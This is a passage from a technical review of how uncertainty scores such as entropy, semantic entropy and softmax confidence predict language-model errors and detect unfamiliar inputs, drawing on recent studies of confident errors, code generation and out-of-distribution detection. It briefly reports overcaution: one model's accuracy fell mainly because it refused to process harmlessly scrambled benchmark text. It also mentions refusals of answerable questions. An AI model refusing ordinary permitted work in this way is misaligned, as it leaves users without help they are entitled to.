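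A question can also look very unfamiliar without being much harder for a capable model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of competition problems, for example by writing it in a winding path, without changing the mathematics. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but much more for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, distance from ordinary text was usually a poor predictor of error, although one vertical layout reduced Gemini's accuracy to 65%, from 99% with the horizontal version.

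### When closeness helps and when it harms

Closeness to the training data makes a correct answer more likely when the corpus often and consistently states the fact the question asks for. It makes errors more likely when the nearest or most common material gives the wrong answer to the question. This happens when the corpus repeats a mistake, a frequent association overrides a rarer one, or someone has changed a detail of a familiar problem.

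Whether closeness predicts correct answers therefore depends on the mix of questions, even when the model and its training data stay the same. Suppose a model always repeats the memorized answer when a question looks familiar, and gets 60% of unfamiliar questions right. If 5 of 100 familiar-looking questions have been altered so that the memorized answer is wrong, the model gets 95 of the 100 right, and closeness predicts higher accuracy. If 60 have been altered, it gets only 40 right, and closeness predicts lower accuracy.

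Ordinary trivia sets contain few altered questions, which may be why counts of relevant documents predict correct answers so well on them. A score tested only on ordinary trivia could look reliable and then fail on a contract that differs from a standard form in one clause.

Wrong answers can be closer to the training data than right ones. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues inferred this from the lower epistemic scores of wrong answers, but it should happen mainly where a familiar answer competes with the correct one.

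## How often low uncertainty goes with wrong answers

Many researchers have compared models' uncertainty with the correctness of their answers, without searching a training corpus. Wrong answers usually have higher entropy than right ones, but the difference is often small and sometimes reverses.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had verifiable answers. The other half asked about things like invented people, fictional diseases and future events, so the right response was to decline to answer. Pooled across the models, entropy was a fairly clear signal of fabrication, with an AUROC of 0.757. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.28 to 0.36, which means they tended to state more confidence when they were making something up.

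Mason and Anand also measured how useful entropy is for choosing which outputs to check when someone can check only some of them. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were correct. Checking the 30% of outputs selected by entropy raised this to 90.2%. If checking always corrects an error, checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83%. Entropy therefore caught about 60% of the errors, twice as many as random checks would, and missed the other 40%. Selecting outputs by length raised accuracy to 87.6%, so much of the benefit was available without access to probabilities. The test may have been easier than ordinary use, because a question about a fictional disease differs from one about a capital city in more ways than whether the model knows the answer.

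### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced in 2023, measures disagreement about meaning, so that differences in wording alone add little to it. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in a paper in *Nature* to detect hallucinations. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often about ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model usually judges.
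3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the group totals.

Suppose we ask a model ten times where Marie Curie was born, and it answers "Warsaw" four times, "In Warsaw" three times and "Warsaw, Poland" three times. Entropy is 1.57 bits if we count each wording separately, but semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is zero. If five answers are Warsaw and five are Paris, semantic entropy is 1 bit. If all ten are Paris, semantic entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong.

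Newer evaluations find that semantic entropy has little or no advantage over simpler measures. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared six scores by their prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when the most uncertain answers are rejected first. A PRR of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means rejecting every wrong answer before any right one. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.64, while the probability of the most likely sampled answer, which doesn't require grouping answers by meaning, had a PRR of 0.74.

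*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 measures on five models. For questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy had an average PRR of 0.589, and token entropy averaged over the answer had 0.593. Semantic entropy also did worse than p(1 − p) in the TriviaQA test by Grünefeld and colleagues.

### What a threshold leaves behind

A developer can use any of these scores to decide which answers to show and which to withhold or pass to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong.

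| Entropy of the answer (invented data) | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Medium | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| High | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Withholding the high-entropy answers lowers the error rate among the rest from 25% to about 16%. Withholding the medium-entropy answers as well lowers it to 8%, but the system then shows only half of its answers. The withheld half contains 290 right answers and 210 wrong ones.

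All 40 low-entropy errors remain. If these errors occur at the same rate throughout the low-entropy group, a stricter threshold will withhold more answers without bringing the error rate below 8%. Entropy has an AUROC of 0.77 in this example (counting ties as half), slightly higher than in Mason and Anand's test. A score can therefore rank answers fairly well and still leave confident errors that no threshold can remove without also withholding many correct answers.

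### Errors on questions a model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong simply because it learned a wrong answer, for example from a mistake repeated in its training data. To exclude such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model had already answered correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later repeated this search with a wider range of prompts in *HACK*.

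Both studies use the same test of whether a model knows an answer. The model answers the question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and passes if all six answers match the reference exactly. In *HACK*, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

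*HACK* then asked the same questions with different introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a weaker student only needs to pass an exam. Others were neutral requests or instructions to be accurate. The models now got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, and they made errors even when told to be accurate. For example, a Llama model that had always named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal changed its answer to the Arctic fox.

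Six matching answers are good evidence that a model knows the answer, but they don't prove that its knowledge is secure. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which favors the most likely answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right answer and 0.2 to one wrong answer, at this temperature it gives the right answer 94% of the time, so it would pass the test about 74% of the time.

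Simhi and colleagues checked their classification by shifting the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models had passed, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had failed all six times. The test therefore separates two kinds of error, although the shift left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

*HACK* used three scores to decide which errors were highly certain: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each score, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer counted as certain, depending on the model, the score and the question set, with some variation between prompts. Even semantic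 entropy classed 23% of these errors on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions as certain for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral.

These are shares of a small group of errors, not of all answers. In one TriviaQA test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the base Mistral model got 18,916 known questions right and 691 wrong. About 20% of the errors were above the threshold, which makes roughly 140 confident errors, or 0.7% of the known questions. The studies leave out questions the model could not answer, so they don't show how common confident errors are overall.

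What counts as "highly certain" also depends on the model. Simhi and colleagues list one example in which the first token of the wrong answer had a probability of only 0.31. Instruction-tuned models could be far more confident. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

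Some of the listed errors are debatable. For a question about the number of different species in an area, the reference answer is "biodiversity", but "species richness", which was counted as an error, fits the question better. Another question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the remake. Other errors are plain mistakes, such as the answer, given with a probability of 0.99, that J.K. Rowling was the publisher of a Harry Potter book. The *HACK* researchers checked 40 errors by hand and found only one answer that was essentially correct.

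Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors that occurred with either the child's or the student's introduction occurred with both, compared with 5% for random selections of the same number of errors. But the overlap was 23% for the least confident errors, so most of this consistency may arise because the model's confidence on a given question stays similar when the introduction changes.

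### Programs that fail their tests

Computer programs allow a stricter test because researchers can run them. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 164 tasks from HumanEval+, 378 from MBPP+ and 1,140 from the harder BigCodeBench. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests and the AUROC of entropy for detecting failures.

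| Model | HumanEval+: passed | HumanEval+: AUROC | MBPP+: passed | MBPP+: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1% | 0.630 | 46.0% | 0.570 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 0.615 | 66.1% | 0.567 |
| OpenCoder | 78.0% | 0.639 | 71.2% | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 0.635 | 65.9% | 0.629 |

Entropy separated passing programs from failing ones better than guessing, but the two groups' entropy values overlapped heavily. None of the other 16 scores calculated during or after generation reached 0.70 either. One reason is that a program can contain a serious mistake without any improbable code. In one task, a passing program compared every pair of numbers in a list and a failing one compared only neighbors, but the model gave the tokens of both programs similar average probabilities.

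Keeping only the programs generated with the most certainty, measured by average token probability, raised the pass rate for some models but not others. On MBPP+, 66% of CodeLlama's top tenth of programs by this measure passed, compared with 46% of all its programs. OpenCoder's pass rate was 71% in both cases.

On BigCodeBench, the same method selected no passing programs for CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder, whether Rathnasuriya and Yang chose the most certain tenth by token probability or by entropy. About 7% and 8% of the models' programs passed overall, so a random tenth (114 programs) would contain about seven and nine passing ones, respectively. Some failed programs may have had low uncertainty because they were repetitive or mostly boilerplate, and therefore easy to predict.

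Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of failing programs. OpenCoder's failing MBPP+ programs had an average entropy of 0.48 before tuning and 0.24 after. The entropy of its passing programs changed by a similar amount, and the AUROC of entropy did not change reliably. Entropy also fell for DeepSeek-Coder's failing programs, but the AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. A drop in entropy after training therefore doesn't show whether entropy has become a better or worse predictor of errors.

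In smaller models, the uncertainty score that best predicted correctness also depended on the model. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between uncertainty and passing the tests on HumanEval. For average token entropy, the correlation was −0.42 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, −0.23 with a Qwen model of the same size and −0.22 with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Entropy accounted for about 17% of the variation in outcomes for Llama and 5% for the other two. A classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states showed nearly the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.20 for Llama, −0.48 for Qwen and −0.42 for DeepSeek.

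The study's highest correlations, up to 0.84, are for a score called P(True), which here means the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, not the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Because this score measures success directly, its correlations aren't evidence that a model's uncertainty predicts success.

Rakasi and colleagues also had each model rewrite a program whenever the classifier reported high uncertainty. The share of correct programs fell in five of six comparisons, but the changes were small. On HumanEval, where the comparison used only 31 problems, the three models lost three, one and one correct programs. On 155 BigCodeBench problems, two models lost five and six, and the third gained nine. The result shows that detecting uncertainty isn't enough to fix an error, because a new attempt can replace a correct program with a wrong one, though it doesn't show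 that rewriting is harmful in general.

### How ambiguity distorts the signal

Predictive entropy can be high because a question has several right answers. A model that gives equal probability to eight right answers has an entropy of 3 bits, while a model that splits its probability equally between two wrong answers to another question has an entropy of only 1 bit.

*Why Don't You Know?* tests this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has more than one, such as a question asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks a detail the model would need to answer it, and a response counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification. The table gives the average PRR across the five models.

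| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Correct outputs had higher uncertainty on questions with several right answers, so they looked more like errors. Grouping by meaning can't prevent this, because the valid answers mean different things. For two of the models, though, some scores did slightly better on these questions than on those with one answer. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 used only scores that don't require token probabilities. Those scores also performed worse as the researchers added other sources of uncertainty.

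When a question was underspecified, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it, with less uncertainty than when they got a clear question wrong. The grading rule counts nearly all of these answers as errors, even if a user would have been happy with the model's guess. The low uncertainty is still misleading, because the score doesn't show that the question had other interpretations.

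An underspecified question can also produce high uncertainty if the model's answers split between possible readings. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of asking how many levels *Pac-Man* has, where both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops increasing) are acceptable answers. An error predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. When the researchers added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to zero. Ambiguity can therefore hide errors or create false alarms, depending partly on whether the model settles on one reading and whether the grader accepts any reasonable reading or requires the model to ask for clarification.

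Adding the ambiguity estimate raised semantic entropy's PRR on TriviaQA from 0.64 to 0.76. This may be slightly optimistic, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues tuned and evaluated their method on the same questions. Ambiguity is also hard to detect. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on a set with human labels for ambiguity.

### Refusals and citations

Mason and Anand warn that when a model has learned to decline questions, its refusals have about the same entropy as confident, correct answers. Low entropy then no longer indicates that the model knows the answer. Refusing a question that has no answer is correct, so the low entropy causes no problem for someone looking for errors. But refusing a question that does have an answer is a confident failure, and an entropy threshold would let it through. Software can often recognize refusals by their wording and treat them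 separately.

Mason and Anand found that models produced invented citations with lower entropy than real ones. They suggest that a model can easily generate an author, a year and a plausible title, but may have more trouble recalling the specific details of a real reference. A filter that rejects high-entropy citations would therefore tend to reject real ones and keep invented ones.

They therefore tried checking whether cited sources exist, and used entropy only for the other questions. When they could check 30% of the outputs, this raised overall accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%. When they could check only 10%, it lowered accuracy slightly compared with entropy alone, from 81.7% to 81.1%.

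## Why classifier uncertainty is a poor test for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have long used a classifier's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because it takes almost no computation and often works fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the standard baseline, which treats an input as suspect if the classifier's highest class probability is low. A measure closely related to entropy gave very similar results. The baseline distinguished in-distribution (ID) photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95 when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

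Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against taking the probabilities literally. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. The baseline did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. When applied to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it barely separated newspapers from blogs, with an AUROC of 0.61.

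*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reported that softmax confidence reached AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, depending on the dataset and network. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Softmax confidence's usefulness here was puzzling because a single network has no obvious way to represent epistemic uncertainty, and ReLU networks become more confident as an input grows without limit.

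Pearce and colleagues explain the result by two tendencies of trained networks. One is that training spreads the classes evenly in the final layer, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. When the researchers forced the classes into less even arrangements, accuracy hardly changed but OOD detection got worse. The other is that a deep network filters out everything except the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar input usually has few of those features, or has them in unusual combinations. With K classes, a simplified formula for the resulting confidence is

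confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖(1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here ‖z‖ is the strength of the final-layer features, and θ is the angle between them and the direction of the best-matching class. With ten classes, strong features that match a class perfectly (‖z‖ = 10, cos θ = 1) give a confidence above 0.999. Weaker features that match less well (‖z‖ = 3, cos θ = 0.5) give a confidence of 0.41. Kang, Setlur and colleagues later measured shrinking representations, which is consistent with this account.

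In networks trained from scratch on small images, predictive entropy detected unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 0.884, while an estimate of training-data density around each input's final-layer features reached 0.926. Pearce and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to unfamiliar inputs that have the same final-layer features as familiar ones. No score calculated from those features alone can separate these inputs from familiar ones.

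### Which label, or whether any label fits

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that classifier uncertainty has a more basic problem than imperfect scores. It measures doubt about which of the classifier's labels applies to an input, whereas out-of-distribution detection is meant to determine whether the input came from the training distribution at all. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

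Bayes' rule shows why. If cats and dogs are equally common, the ideal classifier gives an image x the probability

P(cat | x) = p(x | cat) / (p(x | cat) + p(x | dog))

where p(x | cat) is how likely such an image is among pictures of cats. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Image | Relative likelihood among cats | Relative likelihood among dogs | P(cat) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
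| Cat and dog together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Airplane | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²² | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the prediction. The airplane is almost impossible under either class, but it gets the same entropy as a typical cat. The picture of a cat and a dog has the highest entropy, although it could easily have come from the training data. Calibrating the classifier better on cats and dogs wouldn't help, because these probabilities are already correct given that the image shows one or the other.

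Li and colleagues produced a similar failure with a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as its confidence on real trucks. Other networks may well be uncertain about most dogs, for the reasons Pearce and colleagues give. But training on cars and trucks rewards a network only for telling the two apart, so any uncertainty about dogs is a side effect.

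### Errors in both directions

Li and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs show several objects, so more than one label is valid. Classifiers were significantly more uncertain about these images than about other ID images. When the researchers used only these images as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, as the OOD set, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A detector that rejects uncertain inputs would therefore reject many ordinary photographs because they show several objects.

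Uncertainty scores also often failed to flag unfamiliar images. Across 14 models and three out-of-distribution datasets, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted, on average, 66.5% of out-of-distribution images. With entropy as the score, the average was also above 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all the uncertainty scores performed about as well as guessing.

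Some of these errors may come from the test sets. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that several popular OOD sets include images that show an ImageNet class, so a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse score. But ImageNet-OOD was built to avoid this problem, and error rates on it were generally higher than on the textures.

Mistakes in a benchmark can make a good detector look worse than guessing. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to memos, a class labeled OOD even though it was in the model's training data. The detector had correctly treated memos as familiar. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911.

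Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a similar dataset with sentences from image captions, FPR@95 was between 0.95 and 0.96 for all four uncertainty scores. Random scores would have an FPR@95 of 0.95, so uncertainty was no better than chance at this threshold. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, the paper's text reports an FPR@95 above 0.92, but its table lists values from 0.83 to 0.88.

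The SNLI result is less of a problem for someone who cares only about wrong answers, because SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI and a confident prediction there may well be correct. In a covariate shift like this one, the inputs change but the labels still apply. In a semantic shift, such as an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, no available label is right. Li and colleagues point out that for many covariate shifts, such as X-rays from a different hospital, users would rather have a model that copes with the change than one that flags it. But low uncertainty still failed to indicate closeness to the training data, because BART was just as certain about SNLI's captions as about the kinds of text it had learned from.

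### Why better epistemic estimates don't solve the problem

If ambiguity causes the false alarms, one remedy is to use only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Many researchers consider estimating epistemic uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs so closely related that they use the second to test the first. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes OOD detection as a standard way to evaluate epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that an input from a distribution absent from the training data is the clearest case of it.

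Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. They argue that as the amount of ID data grows without limit, the posterior narrows until only one set of parameters remains plausible. Plausible models can then no longer disagree, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input, including OOD inputs. A classifier trained on unlimited images of cats and dogs would therefore have no epistemic uncertainty about an airplane, even though an airplane is neither.

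The logistic classifier with an uncertain slope had an epistemic uncertainty of 0.36 nats at x = 10, far from the training data, when the slope's mean and standard deviation were both 1. With 100 times as much data in the same places, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.1. If the mean stayed at 1, epistemic uncertainty at x = 10 would fall below 0.0001 nats, even though the input would be just as far from the data.

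Li and colleagues took features from an ImageNet classifier and trained one further layer on them to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model with fixed weights. Since only one layer had uncertain weights, the experiment doesn't show how quickly this would happen in a whole network.

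The argument about unlimited data also has exceptions. In a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, as in Young's example with a hidden bit, uncertainty can stay high in one place no matter how much data is collected in another. A large neural network may similarly have combinations of parameters that in-distribution data never constrain. Epistemic uncertainty can then stay high on some unfamiliar inputs, but the model's assumptions determine which ones, and estimating the posterior more accurately doesn't change those assumptions.

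In practice, epistemic uncertainty can still be the better score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of it for a model trained on CIFAR-10, and mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs most reliably. The paper cautions that this advantage may depend on the type of distribution shift. A good result therefore shows that a measure works for the OOD datasets tested, but gives little assurance that it measures epistemic uncertainty correctly.

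### Measuring distance between features

Instead of using uncertainty about labels, a detector can measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

distance = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector for class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features. A difference counts for more in directions where the training features vary little.

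Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. This is closer to what out-of-distribution detection is meant to measure, but it depends on the features that the network learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and the two had almost the same features. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

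Even when the features contain the necessary information, it may be unclear which of them a detector should use. Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to find the combinations of features that worked best for the Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. No real detector could choose features this way, because it would need the OOD images in advance. The features that worked best for ImageNet-OOD also made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

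To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error. That name is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might reduce the gap. On the other hand, the linear classifier had learned from images in the same OOD set it was tested on, an advantage a detector in use wouldn't have.

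In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how large this advantage can be. They trained linear detectors on ID and OOD features, then tested them either on new images from an OOD set used in training or on an OOD set excluded from training. They also tested a score that uses no OOD data. The table gives average AUROCs.

| ID dataset | OOD set used in training | OOD set not used in training | Score without OOD data |
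|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

Most of the apparent gain came from recognizing a particular dataset. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training on the wrong out-of-distribution data was worse than using none. So the gap Li and colleagues found between ordinary detectors and their linear classifier comes partly from information nobody would have in advance. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much detectors could improve, but the results support their claim that the best features depend on which unfamiliar inputs arrive.

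### Teaching a classifier to be uncertain

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual task and also trains it to give every class the same probability on a separate set of outliers. The classifier's uncertainty is then somewhat related to how unfamiliar an input is, at least for inputs like those outliers.

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way and found that detection improved on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of familiar objects that came from other collections or had added noise and blur. The training had made the model uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

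An explicit "other" class had a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other" but often failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### How much pretraining helps

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that detection doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and that pretraining has improved it. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reported that a network pretrained on a large image collection distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of 0.85. When Pearce and colleagues tested pretrained networks on images unrelated to their task, such as flowers shown to a classifier of satellite images, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.995.

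More recent models do well at out-of-distribution detection even without labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) calculated Mahalanobis distances from the features of DINOv3, a family of image models that learn without labels. They used 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and two difficult out-of-distribution sets.

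| DINOv3 model | AUROC on SSB-hard | AUROC on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.908 |

This clear improvement comes from measuring distance between features, so it doesn't show that label uncertainty has become a better test. Training a model to classify can even undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series, on ImageNet-1k made detection worse on three of four OOD sets.

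Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps, but find that substantial error remains on similar inputs. With the highest class probability as the detection score, FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77% for ResNet-50, an older standard network, and 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. With that DINOv2 model's features, even the linear classifier trained on the OOD images had an error above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

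In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues found an even larger gap between easy and hard cases. They collected 655 mislabeled images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labeled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large pretrained classifier, and reported the best result for each out-of-distribution set.

| OOD set | FPR@95 |
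|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Mislabeled ImageNet images | 65.0% |

The best of the eight pretrained classifiers tested still accepted 64.4% of the mislabeled images. These figures are optimistic, because someone using a detector can't choose the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results.

The information needed to recognize the mislabeled images was often available. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with written labels. When they gave one such model, SigLIP2, the names of the classes actually shown in the OOD images, its FPR@95 fell to 6.0%, compared with about 51% when it used names that a language model had suggested in advance. SigLIP2 could recognize a Denison barb when it had that name to compare with the image, but the list of ImageNet classes does not include the name.

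These benchmarks also show that "OOD" can have little to do with distance from the training data. The mislabeled images come from the same collection as the ID images, and the training set probably contains similar mistakes. They are OOD only because none of the 1,000 labels fits. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that some classifiers were pretrained on. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for those classifiers. Having trained on the same images or similar ones made them better at recognizing that an image belonged to none of the 1,000 classes.

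Detection with pretrained models can therefore be a useful filter when unfamiliar inputs are very different from familiar ones. At the 95% threshold, the best detector for EVA02-L accepts about 12 of every 1,000 OOD plant images, but about 650 of every 1,000 images like the mislabeled ones. A developer who knows what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect can measure the error rate beforehand. For other kinds, the developer can't tell from an uncertainty below the threshold whether an input is familiar or an OOD input that the detector missed.

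## Detecting unfamiliar inputs to text-generating models

A model that writes text has no fixed list of labels, and its training data may include much of the public web, so it is hard to say which inputs are out of distribution (OOD) for it. A common formal definition counts a text as OOD if its density under the training distribution is below some threshold. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) use this definition for small models but see obstacles to extending it to large ones. Developers keep their training data secret, and the data are so broad that OOD examples are hard to find. Training also has several phases, so it isn't clear which phase's data define the distribution.

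Researchers therefore usually pick a narrower reference and call a text OOD if it differs from that.

| Reference | Example of in-distribution (ID) text | Example of OOD text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning domain | BBC articles, for a model fine-tuned to summarize them | Transcripts of casual chats |
| Date cutoff | Articles from before the training data end | Articles from afterwards |
| Task type | Arithmetic word problems | Precalculus problems |

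Under all of these definitions, OOD text can resemble the pretraining data. For example, an article from after the cutoff can report new events in wording the model has seen many times. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) explicitly defines OOD text as text that differs from the reference for a particular deployment, whether or not similar text occurred in pretraining.

A definition of OOD can also mix unfamiliarity with other properties, such as difficulty. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) used Llama 2, whose training data are undisclosed, and accepted a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the base model's abilities. By that standard, a hard problem that appeared in the training data could count as OOD.

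### Why unfamiliar text can be more probable

High perplexity seems a natural sign of unfamiliar text. To see why it can fail, suppose that texts come from a source q and a model p assigns them probabilities. The average negative log-probability is

E[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the source, the part of the loss that no model can avoid. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with p instead of q. It is zero only if the two distributions match. A mismatch between the model and the source raises only the KL term, but perplexity depends on the sum of both terms. The figures in this invented example are in bits per token.

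| Text | Entropy of source | KL divergence | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar news articles | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar, repetitive machine logs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A detector that flags high perplexity would flag the news before the logs, even though the model predicts news perfectly and logs badly.

A model trained on news can assign a higher probability to a log than to a news text because there are far fewer typical logs than typical news texts. For passages of 100 tokens, there are about 2³⁰⁰ typical news texts with a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰ each, so together they have nearly all the model's probability. There are only about 2¹⁰⁰ typical logs, with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ each. Each log is far more probable than each news text, but the chance that the model would generate any log is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

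This problem first drew attention in work on images. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that generative models could assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution images. According to Saghir, later papers proposed background statistics and image complexity as further explanations.

Li and colleagues, who criticized the use of classifier uncertainty for this task, have a related objection to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

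p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)

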